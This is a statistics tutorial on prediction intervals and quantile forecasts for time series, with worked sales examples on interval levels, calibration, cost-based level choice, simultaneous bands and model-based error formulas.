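# Quantile Forecasts and Prediction Intervals for Time Series

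## What an 80% or 95% forecast interval says

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a firm's monthly sales or a country's quarterly inflation. A forecast of its next value can be a single number, called a point forecast, or a range with a stated probability of containing that value. Such a range is called a prediction interval, and the probability is commonly 80% or 95%. National weather centres issue prediction intervals for temperature and rainfall, and epidemiologists do so for the spread of disease, as Allen, Burnello and Ziegel note in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025).

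*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) uses the example of a sales manager to explain why intervals are worth the extra trouble in practice. The manager would prefer a single target figure to a range, but still has to decide how much stock to make. Too much ties up money in inventory and too little loses sales, and a single figure doesn't show how likely either is.

Suppose a firm sold 500 units in the latest month. The point forecast for next month is also 500, and the one-month forecast error (the actual figure minus the forecast) has a standard deviation of 40 units. The forecast origin is the time when the forecaster makes the forecast, and the horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead, here one month. An interval must be stated with both its origin and its horizon because, as Chatfield points out, errors tend to grow with the horizon for nearly all methods.

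### From a distribution to an interval

An interval usually comes out of something larger, the predictive distribution: the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible values of a future observation, given the information available at the origin. Write Y for next month's sales. The cumulative function F gives, for any number y, the probability that sales come in at or below it:

$$F(y) = P(Y \le y \mid \text{information at the origin}).$$

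If the forecaster assumes the errors are normally distributed, F(500) is 0.5 and F(540), one standard deviation above the mean, is about 0.84.

The quantile function goes the other way. It takes a probability τ and returns the value that sales should fall at or below with that probability:

$$Q(\tau) = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge \tau\},$$

which is the smallest y at which F reaches τ. The 0.9 quantile is the 90th percentile, and in the example it is about 551 units.

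A central prediction interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile, where α is the probability left outside. The outcome has a chance of α/2 of landing below the interval and the same chance of landing above it. The interval's nominal level is 1−α. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and the ends are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The documentation of aeon, a software toolkit for time series, gives the same rule in terms of the level c, with the ends at the quantiles 0.5−c/2 and 0.5+c/2. Only 60% of the probability lies between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which are easily mistaken for the ends of an 80% interval.

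With a normal distribution the quantiles reduce to a formula that Chatfield calls the source of most intervals in practice: the point forecast, plus or minus a multiplier times the standard deviation of the forecast error. The formula assumes that the point forecast has no systematic bias as well as that the errors are normal. For the example it gives these ranges:

| Nominal level | Percentiles | Multiplier | Interval (units) | Width |
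|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25th and 75th | 0.67 | 473 to 527 | 54 |
| 80% | 10th and 90th | 1.28 | 449 to 551 | 103 |
| 95% | 2.5th and 97.5th | 1.96 | 422 to 578 | 157 |
| 99% | 0.5th and 99.5th | 2.58 | 397 to 603 | 206 |

For any normal forecast, the 95% interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the 80% interval, because the two extend 1.96 and 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre. Here the first 80 points of probability span 103 units, and the next 15 add 54 more because the bell curve is low that far out. A strip one unit wide holds about 1% of the probability at 500 and about 0.15% at 578. The ratio of widths is larger for distributions with heavier tails than the normal, meaning more probability far from the centre. It is about 1.9 for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice.

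A forecaster can give an 80% interval of 449 to 551 and a 95% interval of 422 to 578 from the same distribution. Without the levels, a manager might think the two ranges came from a bold forecaster and a cautious one. The 95% interval adds the ranges 422 to 449 and 551 to 578, each with 7.5% of the probability. A colleague whose 80% interval is 460 to 540 disagrees with this forecast, since under a normal distribution that interval implies a standard deviation of 31 instead of 40. Comparing forecasters this way requires intervals at the same level.

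A forecast interval does not have to come from a bell curve. Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get an ensemble of m forecasts. If the real temperature is equally likely to take any rank among them, the range from the lowest forecast to the highest is a central interval at level (m−1)/(m+1). *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* (2024) assigns this level to a raw ensemble. The range is an 80% interval with nine members and a 95% interval with 39.

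When a quantity comes in whole units, there may be no interval that contains the outcome with exactly the stated probability. Suppose a spare part sells no units in a month with probability 0.85, one unit with probability 0.10 and two with probability 0.05. The 0.1 quantile is 0 and the 0.9 quantile is 1, so the "80%" interval runs from 0 to 1 and contains the outcome with probability 0.95. No choice of whole numbers gives exactly 80%. Allen and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a correct central interval, which the spare-part interval meets. The chance of falling strictly below the lower limit must be at most α/2, and the chance of falling at or below it must be at least α/2. The same conditions apply to the upper limit, with "above" in place of "below".

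Their definition also lets us check each tail separately, which counting hits alone does not. The range from zero to 534 units also has an 80% probability of containing next month's sales, but nearly all the misses would be on the high side. Such non-central intervals can be useful, but the risk of a miss differs between the two sides.

### What the probability refers to

The 80% is the forecaster's probability that the month's sales will fall inside the interval, given the information available at the forecast origin. Once the month ends, the sales figure is known to be inside or outside the interval, so the 80% no longer applies. If a large order arrives mid-month, the forecaster will have a new distribution and a new interval, but the old interval was not wrong for leaving out an order that was not yet known.

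Statisticians spell this out in two ways. In the Bayesian reading, the probability is a degree of belief about this particular next value, given these particular data. The forecaster has a model with unknown parameters θ (the average level of sales, say, and the spread), and the data x leave some values of θ more plausible than others. The predictive distribution averages the model's forecasts over them:

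$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta.$$

The interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile of the result. In *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) trace the idea to a 1774 memoir by Laplace.

In the frequentist reading, the probability describes the procedure that produces the intervals. Suppose the data and the next value were drawn repeatedly from the same source, with a new interval computed each time. A method is exact if a share 1−α of those intervals contain their outcome, whatever the true parameters, and conservative if at least that share do. Tian and colleagues explain that the stated level is called "nominal" because many methods are only approximately correct, so their actual coverage can differ from it.

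The imagined repetition includes re-estimating the model each time, as the Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) make clear. If a forecaster estimates the model once and keeps using the result, the share of outcomes inside the intervals will be close to 1−α but not equal to it, and making more forecasts from the same estimates will not close the gap. Suppose the true standard deviation of the sales errors is 40. If the forecaster estimates it from past data as 36, the "95%" intervals will contain about 92% of outcomes. An estimate of 44 would give about 97%.

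The two readings can produce the same pair of numbers, but according to *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), subjective Bayesian statements about a prediction cannot be refuted, whereas frequentist ones can in principle be checked. The paper still finds the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior beliefs with care, because decisions concern the data actually at hand. However, the Bayesian approach usually requires a strict assumption that the model is correct. The paper recommends the frequentist kind for someone who mainly wants the stated level to hold on average over repetitions, under weaker assumptions. That division seems fair, though most users of a sales forecast want both a sensible range for next month and a source whose past ranges have contained actual sales about as often as stated.

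Each period happens only once, so in practice the check uses the intervals a forecaster has issued over time. Empirical coverage is the share of realised outcomes that fell inside the intervals issued for them. If 45 of 60 monthly outcomes fell inside their 80% intervals, empirical coverage is 75%. Judging whether the five-point shortfall is more than chance requires a formal test.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Their sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions or intervals are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in 2007 that forecasters seek the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) bases its account of the shortest interval on this principle.

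An 80% interval can contain the outcome 80% of the time on average and still miss far more often in some months. Suppose the firm's sales vary much more in December than in other months, but the forecaster uses the same width all year. The intervals might contain the outcome 85% of the time in the other eleven months and 25% of the time in December, which averages to exactly 80% even though the December interval is close to useless. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) distinguishes two definitions of coverage, a probability averaged over all cases and a probability that holds in each kind of case. A manager planning for Christmas needs the second, which an overall count of hits cannot establish.

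Every forecast interval depends on some condition, such as future errors being similar in size to past ones. Most forecasters leave the condition unstated, but some institutions include it in the forecast. The Reserve Bank of Australia gave a 70% probability that underlying inflation over the year to the December quarter of 2014 would be between 1.6% and 3.2%, if its errors were similar in size to those it had made from 1993 to 2011.

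### Misses

A correct 95% interval misses one time in twenty, and a correct 80% interval one time in five. Sales of 590 next month would fall outside both of the firm's ranges without proving either wrong. The Carnegie Mellon University notes plot daily deaths in Chicago against temperature with a 95% band around the fitted line, and some days lie outside it. According to the notes, this is no cause for alarm in itself, since the band should hold only about 95% of the points. A long run of 80% intervals with no misses would be more suspicious, because it would suggest that the ranges were too wide.

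The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of forecasts. If the firm issues a correct 95% interval every month for a year, and a miss in one month has no bearing on the next, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Chatfield warns that it is also well above 5% when a forecaster issues 95% intervals for all twelve months in advance. The errors at different horizons are then related, so the multiplication no longer applies, and a range meant to hold for the whole year at once needs special methods.

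A reader also can't tell from the level how far outside the interval a miss will fall. Under the normal distribution, sales that exceed 578 exceed it by 15 units on average. Under the Student t distribution mentioned earlier, scaled so that its 95% interval is also 422 to 578, the average excess is 46 units. A firm that can absorb a shortfall of 15 units but not 46 needs more information about the distribution than one interval provides.

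### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is a range for a single future observation, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, usually a model parameter such as an average. Individual observations vary around the average even if we know the average exactly.

A forecast interval for next month's sales is much wider than a confidence interval for average sales. Suppose, for this comparison only, that monthly sales vary independently around a constant average with a standard deviation σ of 40, and that the mean of the past n = 100 months is 500. That mean estimates the true average with a variance of σ²/n, so its standard deviation is 40/10 = 4 units. The error in forecasting next month's sales includes both the error in this estimate and the month's own variation, so its variance is σ²(1 + 1/n) and its standard deviation is about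 40.2 units.

- The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 492 to 508.
- The 95% prediction interval for next month runs from 421 to 579.

The confidence interval is about a tenth as wide as the prediction interval. With 10,000 months of data, it would shrink to less than one unit on either side of 500, while the prediction interval would stay at about 422 to 578. If a firm used 492 to 508 as its range for next month's sales, actual sales would fall inside it only about 15% of the time.

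Prediction intervals and confidence intervals also behave differently when the data are transformed, for instance by taking the logarithm of sales. Exponentiating the ends of a prediction interval for log sales gives a prediction interval for sales, because an increasing function preserves the order of values. Doing the same to a confidence interval for average log sales does not give one for average sales, as the Carnegie Mellon University notes warn, because the average of a logarithm is generally not the logarithm of the average.

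The terms "prediction interval" and "confidence interval" have long been confused. Fisher derived an interval for a new observation in 1935, but the earliest use of "prediction interval" that Tian and colleagues report is by Proschan in 1953, who preferred it because "confidence interval" generally referred to population parameters. In March 2013, the statistician Rob Hyndman wrote about the difference on his blog, *Hyndsight*, and complained that he often had to correct the error among students. The Australian central bank also labels its 70% range for inflation a confidence interval, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of neural networks for forecasting, uses the same term for the range between a model's 10% and 90% quantiles. Both are prediction intervals because they are ranges for a future observation.

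## Choosing which interval to issue

A forecaster could use one predictive distribution to give the sales manager the range 449 to 551, the range 422 to 578, the single figure 551, or a range for the whole year's sales. All of them can be correct at once. Which one is useful depends on what the manager will do with it, and it is best to settle this before modelling because not every model can produce all four.

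### The level

Most forecasters choose the coverage level by convention. Landon and Singpurwalla (2007), in *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*, list 90%, 95% and 99% as typical, and argue that forecasters should base the level on costs. A wide interval is costly because the user has to prepare for every outcome in it, and a narrow one is costly when the outcome falls outside. They choose the width that minimizes the expected sum of the two costs.

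The best interval is easiest to calculate when the penalties for width and for misses are proportional to their size. Suppose each unit of width adds a penalty of 1, and each unit by which sales Y exceed the upper limit u adds a penalty of λ. Raising u by one unit always adds 1 and saves λ if sales turn out higher than u, so it is worth doing as long as λ × P(Y > u) is more than 1. The best upper limit therefore leaves a probability of 1/λ above it, and the same reasoning applies to the lower limit. A miss penalty of 10 on each side gives the central 80% interval, a penalty of 40 gives the 95% interval, and a penalty of 200 gives the 99% interval. Few firms would say that a unit of miss is 200 times as bad as a unit of width, but a firm that plans around 99% limits is acting as if it were.

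Landon and Singpurwalla consider a university that has to set aside money for its second-year students before it knows how many first-years will return. The forecast is normal with mean 2,140 and variance 396. The penalty for width is the square root of the width, and the penalty for a miss is the squared distance outside the range, divided by 40 for a miss above and by 10 for a miss below. The expected total penalty is lowest at a width of 62 students, which gives an 88% interval. These penalties are illustrative, and the best level is sensitive to them. Multiplying both miss penalties by four raises it to about 97%.

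Landon and Singpurwalla concede that the best level under this approach can also change from one forecast to the next. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) treats this variation as an advantage. In its idealised version, where the true distribution is known, the probability of covering the outcome varies from case to case to suit the decision, and only the average probability has to meet the stated level.

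The amount of data also limits the choice. With 60 past monthly errors, a firm can expect about six beyond each end of an 80% interval, 1.5 beyond each end of a 95% interval, and 0.3 beyond each end of a 99% interval. It would need 200 months, or nearly 17 years, to expect even one error beyond each 99% limit. A forecaster with less data must get the 99% limits from an assumed distribution, and the choice of distribution can change them a lot. For example, a normal distribution and a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom can both have a 95% interval of 422 to 578. Their 80% limits then differ by 11 units on each side, but their 99% limits differ by 41, because the normal interval is 397 to 603 and the Student t interval is 356 to 644.

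The same problem arises with pre-trained forecasting models, which are neural networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without refitting. Many of them output quantiles only at fixed levels, such as 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warn in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that extending such a forecast to the 0.01 or 0.99 level is unreliable without retraining.

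Granger (1996), in *Can We Improve the Perceived Quality of Economic Forecasts?*, proposed 50% intervals instead of 95% ones. Chatfield explains that they are less affected by outliers and wrong assumptions about the model. He still dislikes issuing a range that has only an even chance of containing the outcome, and would use 90% or perhaps 80% as a compromise. For a firm with a few years of monthly data and no clear idea of its costs, 80% seems the better of the two, because the firm can at least use past errors to check whether the limits are roughly right.

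### When one quantile is enough

Some decisions need only one number. Suppose the firm must order next month's stock now, and unsold units are worthless afterwards. Each lost sale costs 9 and each unsold unit costs 1. If the firm has ordered q units and considers one more, the extra unit stays on the shelf with probability F(q), at a cost of 1. With probability 1 − F(q) it meets a sale that the firm would otherwise have lost, which saves 9. The firm should keep adding units until the two balance:

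$$F(q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o} = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9,$$

where $c_u$ is the cost of being one unit short and $c_o$ the cost of being one unit over. The best order is the 0.9 quantile, or 551 units. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to stock.

Ordering 551 units has an expected cost of about 70, compared with about 160 for ordering the point forecast of 500 and about 82 for ordering 578, the top of the 95% interval. The best order is the top of the 80% interval only because a lost sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit. If it cost three times as much, the best order would be 527, which is the 0.75 quantile and the top of the 50% interval. Neither decision uses the lower limit. A forecaster who knows the cost ratio should issue the quantile, but an interval is better for readers who have different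 costs or who plan for both high and low sales.

### Central or shortest

Many intervals contain 80% of the forecast probability, so choosing a level of 80% does not determine which one to issue. The two usual choices are the central interval, which leaves 10% of the probability on each side, and the shortest interval that contains 80%. They are the same when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

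Sales are often skewed, with a long tail of very good months. Suppose next month's sales have a median of 500 units, and their logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| 80% interval | Range (units) | Width | Probability below | Probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 299 to 835 | 535 | 10% | 10% |
| Shortest | 245 to 741 | 496 | 3.7% | 16.3% |

The density at 299 units, the lower end of the central interval, is 2.8 times the density at 835, the upper end. Moving both ends down therefore adds more probability at the bottom than it removes at the top, so the interval can be narrower with the same coverage. The interval is shortest when the density is the same at both ends, a condition that Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) derive in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. Here the shortest interval is 7% narrower than the central one, but a miss above it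 is more than four times as likely as a miss below, which makes it a poor choice for a firm that fears running out of stock.

The shortest range is more attractive when the distribution has two peaks. For example, sales might be near 200 if a contract falls through and near 800 if it is signed. Most of the central interval would then consist of unlikely values. Two separate short ranges would describe the forecast better, though they would not be a single interval.

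The main dispute is whether anyone can compare such intervals fairly. Askanazi and colleagues imagine a researcher who receives two long series of intervals with the same stated level, along with the outcomes, but doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters used. If both series are calibrated, the usual advice is to prefer the shorter intervals. If either is not calibrated, the researcher needs a penalty that weighs width against coverage. It should favour the shortest correct interval and be computable without knowing the true distribution. The paper finds that the popular penalties generally fail to meet both conditions.

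One of its examples uses the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width, so lower scores are better. The true distribution is heavily skewed (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10), and the stated level is 75%. One forecaster issues the correct shortest interval, which has a width of 0.13 and exactly 75% coverage. The other aims for the central interval but places both ends too high, which gives a width of 0.19 and only 70% coverage. The wider, miscalibrated interval gets the better expected score, 0.26 against 0.29, because the interval score rewards limits close to the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, which the first forecaster was not aiming for.

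An interval is "elicitable" if there is a penalty whose expected value a forecaster can minimise only by reporting that interval. The central interval is elicitable because it consists of two quantiles, each of which has suitable penalties. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove that, for broad classes of distributions that include counts, no such penalty exists for the shortest interval.

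A published example with 80% intervals shows why no penalty can always make the shortest interval the uniquely best one to report. Distribution A spreads 80% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest evenly between 2 and 5, so its shortest interval is 0 to 1. Distribution B is the same except that it spreads the 80% evenly between 0 and 2, so its shortest interval is 0 to 2. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 99% chance of being right and B a 1% chance. Slightly less than 80% of the blended probability lies between 0 and 1, so the shortest interval becomes 0 to 2. The same happens however small the chance of B is, as long as it isn't zero. But the expected penalty is a weighted average of the penalties under A and B, so it changes only gradually as the chance of B grows. If reporting 0 to 1 is strictly better than reporting 0 to 2 under A, it is still better when the chance of B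 is small enough, even though 0 to 2 is then the shortest interval.

Brehmer and Gneiting's proofs leave open whether a suitable penalty exists for mixtures of normal distributions, which are common in practice. The two papers identify much the same problem but draw different conclusions. Askanazi and colleagues see another reason to give up intervals and issue whole distributions, for which good scores exist. Brehmer and Gneiting agree that whole distributions are the gold standard, but recommend central intervals to those who do issue intervals. Their advice is more practical for a firm whose managers want a range, and central intervals are only slightly wider than the shortest ones unless the distribution is very skewed.

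### Changing the scale

Central intervals also stay central when the forecast is converted to another scale. Forecasters often model the logarithm of sales, and converting the quantiles of log sales back gives the quantiles of sales. The same holds for any increasing transformation. A decreasing one, such as turning dollars per euro into euros per dollar, swaps the ends of an 80% central interval but still leaves a 10% probability outside each end.

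The shortest interval depends on the scale used to measure length. In the example, the distribution is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so the shortest interval on that scale is also the central one, and converting it back to units gives 299 to 835. For the same forecast, the shortest interval measured in units is 245 to 741.

The mean of log sales does not convert back to the mean of sales either. It converts back to 500 units, which is the median, while the mean is about 542 because very good months pull it up. A firm that used 500 as its average month would underestimate total sales over a long run by about 8%. The R forecasting package fable corrects for this automatically. R-bloggers' *Non-Gaussian forecasting using fable* (2019) demonstrates the correction on monthly café and restaurant turnover in Victoria, Australia, where the package uses an approximation that works for transformations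 with no known correction formula.

### Counts and zeros

Whole-number outcomes limit the choice of level, as in the earlier example of the spare part that usually sells nothing. With an 85% chance of no sales, 10% of one and 5% of two, the central interval at any level up to 70% is the single value 0, which covers 85% of outcomes. Above 70% and up to 90%, the interval is 0 to 1 and covers 95%. Raising the level from 70% to either 75% or 90% therefore adds the same ten percentage points of coverage.

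More than one interval may also be correct. Brehmer and Gneiting give a distribution on 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four ranges qualify as its central 80% interval: 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3. The first covers 80% of the probability and the last covers all of it, but all four have the same expected interval score, so a forecaster judged by that score has no reason to prefer the narrowest. For slow-selling items, it is usually clearer to state the probability of each small count, or an upper quantile for setting stock levels, than to issue an interval.

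### One month, a whole path or a total

A monthly interval applies to that month alone, not to the coming year as a whole. If the twelve monthly errors are independent and each interval has an 80% chance of containing the actual value, all twelve do so with probability 0.8¹², or about 0.07. If the errors are normal and correlated, the probability is higher, but it reaches 80% only if the intervals always all contain the actual values or all miss them.

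A manager who needs sales to stay within limits all year, because of a fixed warehouse or a loan condition, should ask for a simultaneous band, a set of monthly ranges that all hold together with the stated probability. For an 80% band over twelve months with independent errors, each range must hold with probability 0.8 to the power 1/12, or 98.2%. If every month's error has a standard deviation of 40, the margin on each side grows from 51 units for a separate 80% range to 94. The Bonferroni adjustment, a cruder rule, divides the 20% chance of a miss equally among the months. It requires no assumption about how the errors are related and gives a margin of 96. Both methods give wider bands than necessary when the errors move together.

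Simulated paths avoid this waste. A path is one possible future for the whole year, drawn from the model with the links between months intact. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe the following steps for an 80% band:

1. For each month, find the centre of the simulated values and a measure of their spread.
2. For each path, divide its distance from the centre in each month by that month's spread, and keep the largest of the twelve results.
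3. Find the value c that 80% of these maxima do not exceed.
4. Set each month's range to the centre plus or minus c times the spread.

If the errors were independent and normal, and the spread were the standard deviation, c would be about 2.36. Dependence between months lowers c. The band's reliability depends on the model, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise checking the band on data that were not used to fit the model.

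*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) builds bands from past forecast errors instead of simulated paths, using the same largest-error idea over 96 time steps. With four pre-trained models and a target of 90%, bands with a constant scale contained the whole path 88.3% to 89.5% of the time. Bands whose scale came from the models' candidate forecasts contained it 90.0% to 90.2% of the time but were 17% to 21% wider, which is a large increase for one or two points of coverage.

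A joint forecast can also take a shape other than a band. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) averages the squared errors over all horizons and accepts every path whose average is small enough. It first divides each squared error by its typical size at that horizon, so that the larger errors of later months don't dominate the average. Small errors in some months can then offset a large error in another. For two independent months with a standard deviation of 40, the 80% region includes a path that is 70 units off in one month and exact in the other, whereas the 80% band, with a margin of 65, excludes it. The drawback is that the region can't be drawn as limits on a chart.

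Adding up monthly limits makes the range for the total too wide, because good and bad months partly cancel. For two independent months, each with a standard deviation of 40 units, the 90th percentile of each lies 51 units above its mean, and the two margins add up to 102.5. The standard deviation of the sum is 40 × √2, or 56.6, so the true 90th percentile of the total lies only 72.5 units above its mean. A firm that stocked for the added limits would be stocking to the 96.5th percentile. Over twelve independent months, the added margin is 615 units and the true one is 178. The chance that the total exceeds the added limits is less than one in 200,000.

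The size of the error depends on how the months are related. If the two months' errors have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

$$40\sqrt{2 + 2\rho},$$

which gives a margin of 89 units for a correlation of 0.5, and the full 102.5 only for a correlation of 1. The monthly quantiles are the same in every case, so they cannot tell the manager which margin is right. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove the general point, that infinitely many joint distributions share the same forecasts for each period and disagree about events that involve several periods.

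Forecast means can be added across periods even when quantiles can't. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* shows this with a six-month forecast of Australian gas production. It simulates 10,000 six-month paths and adds up each one. The mean of these totals is 281.7, almost the same as the sum of the six monthly means, 281.8. The quantiles of the totals give an 80% interval of 263 to 301 and a 95% interval of 254 to 311.

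The same paths can answer other questions, such as how likely sales are to fall below 450 in at least two months of the year. Minimize Regret's *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* (2022) calls this method summing and counting. Not every model can produce sample paths. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two-thirds of the pre-trained forecasting models they surveyed gave only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each period. A firm that chose one of those models and later wanted a range for annual sales would have to add its own assumption about how the months move together.

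## Deriving quantiles from a statistical model and its errors

Many forecasting methods produce a single figure for each future month. To turn that figure into quantiles, a forecaster needs to know how large the errors around it are likely to be at each horizon. The forecaster can calculate the error distribution from the model's equations, simulate it, or measure the errors the method would have made in the past.

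### Calculating the errors from the model

For an interval h months ahead, the earlier normal formula becomes

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} \pm z\,\sigma_h,$$

where $\hat{y}_{T+h}$ is the point forecast made at month T, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the h-month forecast error, and z is the normal multiplier, 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. The multiplier is the same at every horizon, so the work lies in finding $\sigma_h$.

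A time-series model divides each month's sales into a part determined by the past and a random shock. Suppose the shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 40$. One month ahead, the forecast error is a single shock, so its standard deviation $\sigma_1$ is also 40. Further ahead, the error combines several shocks, and its size depends on how long each shock's effect lasts.

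In a random walk, shocks last forever. Each month's sales equal the previous month's plus a new shock, so the best forecast for every future month is the latest figure, 500. The error after h months is the sum of h independent shocks. Their variances add up to hσ², which gives

$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{h}.$$

After four months the standard deviation is 40 × 2 = 80, and the 80% interval is about 397 to 603.

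In a first-order autoregression, shocks fade. Sales return towards an average μ, and a fraction φ of each month's deviation from μ carries over to the next month:

$$Y_t - \mu = \phi\,(Y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t.$$

With φ = 0.7, a shock of 40 units adds 28 units to the following month's sales and about 20 to the month after. The four-month error therefore contains the latest shock in full, 0.7 of the one before, 0.49 of the one before that, and 0.343 of the earliest. Squaring these weights and adding them gives the variance, which has a closed form:

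$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}.$$

The standard deviation is about 54 at four months and levels off near 56. If μ is 500, the four-month 80% interval is 430 to 570. Hitchcock, in *Prediction Limits*, gives a real example with 35 measurements of a colour property and an estimated φ of 0.57. Its 95% interval is 19.5 wide one step ahead, 22.5 two steps ahead and 23.8 ten steps ahead.

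Both models belong to the ARIMA family (autoregressive integrated moving average), which describes a series, or its changes from period to period, in terms of past values and past shocks. For any ARIMA model,

$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \psi_j^2,$$

where $\psi_j$ is the share of a shock that is still present j periods later, and $\psi_0$ is 1. In a random walk every $\psi_j$ is 1, and in the first-order autoregression $\psi_j$ is $\phi^j$.

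Simple exponential smoothing lies between the two. The forecast is a running level, and each month the forecaster moves it towards actual sales by a fraction α of the latest error. A fraction α of every shock therefore stays in the level permanently, and the variance is [1 + (h−1)α²]σ². Smoothing by itself gives only a point forecast. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* turns it into a statistical model by specifying a distribution for the errors, usually a normal one with constant variance. Chatfield considers the variance formula reasonable even without an identified model, provided that the one-step errors are uncorrelated and the method ignores no trend or other obvious pattern in the data.

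| Model | σ at 1 month | σ at 4 months | σ at 12 months | 80% interval at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 40 | 80 | 139 | 322 to 678 |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.7 | 40 | 54 | 56 | 428 to 572 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 40 | 45 | 56 | 428 to 572 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 446 to 554 |

All four models give the same interval for next month, but a year ahead the widest interval is more than three times as wide as the narrowest. A small α can make the interval grow too slowly with the horizon. In *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026), 95% intervals with α = 0.1 contained about 88% of outcomes five steps ahead and 74% twenty steps ahead, while coverage with α = 0.3 stayed near 95%. A larger α automatically widens the intervals, so the better coverage doesn't prove that 0.3 tracks the data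 better.

Some software applies the random-walk rule, σ√h, to every method. Chatfield warns against this, and for the autoregression in the table, the rule would make the twelve-month interval 2.5 times too wide. Errors also don't always grow smoothly with the horizon. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the figure from the same month of the previous year, has the same error variance for the first twelve months, and the variance doubles in month thirteen. With multiplicative Holt-Winters smoothing, in which seasonal swings scale with the level of sales, intervals tend to be wider near a seasonal peak and can narrow again afterwards.

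The errors can also scale with sales. *Forecasting with ETS models* notes that exponential smoothing models with additive and multiplicative errors give different intervals. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 40 units at a sales level of 500, or 8%. If the level rises to 800, an additive model still uses 40 units for the next month, but a multiplicative model uses 64.

### What the formula leaves out

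These calculations treat the model as known and only the future shocks as uncertain. According to Chatfield, more than 5% of outcomes typically fall outside 95% intervals, especially when the intervals come from the formula. He gives five possible reasons: the errors are not normal, the model relies on forecasts of other variables, the forecaster has chosen the wrong model, the model's parameters are only estimates, or the process changes.

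The effect of estimated parameters is easiest to calculate when sales vary independently around a constant average. Suppose a firm has only 10 months of such data, with a sample mean of 500 and a sample standard deviation s of 40. The "plug-in" 95% interval treats both estimates as exact and runs from 422 to 578. But the next observation differs from the sample mean with variance σ²(1 + 1/10), and s may be well below or above σ. If sales are normal, the ratio

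$$\frac{Y - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/10}}$$

follows a Student t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The plug-in interval contains Y when this ratio lies within ±1.96/√1.1, or ±1.87, which has a probability of about 90.5%. The interval therefore misses nearly twice as often as stated. An exact 95% interval extends 2.37s on either side of the mean, from 405 to 595. Most of the loss comes from estimating the standard deviation: allowing for the uncertain mean but keeping the multiplier of 1.96 raises coverage only to 91.8%.

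The plug-in interval covers about 94% with 60 observations. In *Forecasting*, a chapter of their textbook on ARIMA models, Box and Jenkins treat the model as known exactly, on the grounds that estimation errors matter little unless the series is short. Chatfield broadly agrees but says these errors could matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and for long horizons.

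Choosing the wrong model can cause much larger coverage errors. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, simulated series of 120 observations from an autoregression with φ = 0.85. The Dickey-Fuller test, a standard statistical test, failed to rule out random-walk behaviour in about 70% of them, so a forecaster could easily fit a random walk to such a series. The 80% formula intervals ten steps ahead would then contain 91.6% of outcomes. The opposite mistake, fitting an autoregression to a random walk, gave coverage of 67.5%.

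Having to choose a model from the data reduces the coverage of prediction intervals, even when the forecaster has the right family of models. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) describes a test on 10,000 simulated series, each with 90 observations for fitting and 10 for checking. When the software was given the correct number of autoregressive terms, moving-average terms and differences, the intervals fell just short of their stated 80% and 95% coverage. When it had to choose these numbers from the data, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap widened with the forecast horizon.

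Searching for the best fit also makes past errors smaller than future ones will be. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to a well-known airline series. Their errors on new data had about twice the standard deviation of their errors on the data used for fitting. The ratio was even larger for more complicated networks, which fitted the past better. If errors are normally distributed with twice the standard deviation a forecaster assumes, a "95%" interval covers only 67% of outcomes.

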